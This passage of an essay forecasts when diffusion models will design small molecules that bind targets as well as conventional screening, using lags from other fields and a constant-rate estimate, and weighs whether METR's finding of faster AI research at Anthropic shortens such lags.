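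The length of a task is only a rough guide to its difficulty for a model. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* cites OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds. The best systems at the time completed a little over 40% of them, though AI could already find information in texts that would take people days to read. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs, and the tasks a model can complete get shorter as the required reliability rises.

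METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take people, are a poor fit for molecular design. Chemists don't place the atoms of a new molecule by hand in a way that METR could time, and the weeks a laboratory needs to test the molecule are not part of the model's task. Neither benchmark trends nor time horizons predict when there will be a good generator of small molecules, so it is worth trying to estimate this from the lags between other domains.

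### A worked forecast for small molecules

The event to forecast is a diffusion model designing small molecules that bind their target proteins at least as often, per molecule made, as those found by conventional computer screening. The comparison must cover at least ten proteins, with the same proteins used for both methods, and laboratories independent of the model's developer must make and test the designed molecules. No published result had met these conditions by December 2026, 57 months after EDM, the first diffusion model for whole molecules.

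In the seven other fields that diffusion entered, the lags from first statement to first competitive result were 0, 0, 8, 10, 14, 48 and 63 months. The median of 10 months gives a forecast of January 2023, but no competitive result had appeared by then. Someone making this forecast in March 2022 would have known only two of the lags, 63 months for images and zero for speech.

A better calculation includes the time already spent waiting. Assume that in every field the event has the same chance of happening each month. The natural estimate of that chance is the number of events divided by the total number of months waited. The seven lags add up to 143 months, and small molecules add 57 months without an event:

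$$r=\frac{7}{143+57}=0.035\ \text{per month}.$$

The chance that the event happens within $t$ more months is $1-e^{-rt}$. It reaches 50% after 20 months, in August 2028, and the middle 80% of outcomes runs from March 2027 to June 2032. The table shows results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Middle date | 80% range | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from EDM, March 2022 | August 2028 | March 2027 to June 2032 | 81% |
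| Count from DDPM, June 2020 | July 2029 | May 2027 to August 2035 | 65% |
| Count from EDM, comparing only with images and text | October 2031 | September 2027 to January 2043 | 44% |
| Count from EDM and add 18 months of laboratory work | February 2030 | September 2028 to December 2033 | 65% |

Moving the start back to DDPM delays the middle date by 11 months. That row leaves out images, the starting point for the lags, and uses the six fields that followed. The laboratory row adds 18 months, the time Insilico took to get from a target to the drug candidate rentosertib. The laboratory date would be earlier if a suitable study has already started.

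The fields probably don't all have the same monthly chance of a competitive result. Five of the seven had one within 14 months, while the other two, images and text, took at least four years. After 57 months, small molecules look more like the slow pair, so the row based only on images and text is worth considering even though it rests on two events. Weighting the four rows equally gives a 64% chance by the end of 2030, and giving more weight to the slow fields would lower it. The ranges also leave out uncertainty in the monthly rate, which is large because there are few fields and they share many methods and researchers.

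The choice of end point affects the forecast more than the choice of start date. EDM beat other generators in computer tests as soon as it appeared. But preclinical work, trials and review usually take 11.5 years after a drug candidate is named, so a candidate named in August 2028 would reach patients in early 2040, if it succeeded. An approval could come earlier, because a company doesn't have to wait for a ten-protein comparison before it starts testing a drug.

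### Whether past lags still apply

In a field with plenty of data, a general method can succeed quickly on benchmarks but still be years from a useful result if the data don't measure what users care about. Many researchers expect general methods to spread quickly wherever there are data. Epoch AI cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods able to use more computation win in the long run. Diffusion's record after 2020 supports this view, since it was competitive in speech and video from the first papers. DiffDock, however, had thousands of measured examples and still produced impossible poses.

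In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from product development and adoption. They argue that the delay comes from these later stages, which are limited by how quickly people and institutions change. Medicine fits their account well, because a faster generator does not shorten clinical trials. Image generators fit it less well, since Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 gained huge numbers of users within months. AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than superforecasters expected. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that buying a tool is only the start of reorganising work around it. The lack of a visible effect on GDP so far is consistent with that reply, but also with an effect that is only a year or two away.

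A newer objection is that AI now speeds up research, so lags from before 2025 overestimate future ones. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

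METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up is uncertain. METR found that Anthropic's internal index of benchmark results was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the change came from AI.

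If the doubling is real, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Suppose better methods and more training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while training compute still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three. Finding those methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress from methods grows with the square root of researchers' work, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much work. Cotra's range for the increase in work is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas are found first.

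Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. The post uses a model in which progress on methods is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

In this model, tripling progress takes 7.4 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but 4.2 times as much if research compute doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Their positions on compute are compatible, because experiments use compute separately from training. Tadepalli and METR still disagree about AI's share, and the redactions make the dispute hard to settle.

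For a forecaster in another field, the size of the speed-up matters less than which part of the lag it affects. If research takes $R$ months, testing takes $L$ months, and AI makes research $s$ times faster, the total is

$$T=\frac{R}{s}+L.$$

In the small-molecule forecast, the middle estimate was 38 months, made up of 20 months of waiting for a good enough model and 18 months of laboratory work. Doubling the speed of research shortens only the wait, reducing the total to 28 months, and a tenfold speed-up reduces it to 20. For a drug with 18 months of discovery and 11.5 years of later stages, doubling the speed of discovery saves only nine months out of 13 years, about 6%.

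It is also unclear whether the acceleration at Anthropic extends to chemistry. METR measured how fast one company's general-purpose models improve on tasks with clear answers. Those models can write code for a chemist and run design programs, as the Claude agents did for protein binders, but that doesn't make a hard synthesis easier. The existing lags can't show whether transfers have become quicker, because every diffusion field in the table had its first paper by April 2023 and its first competitive result by February 2025, before the period of faster progress that METR measured. That evidence will have to come from fields that researchers entered later.
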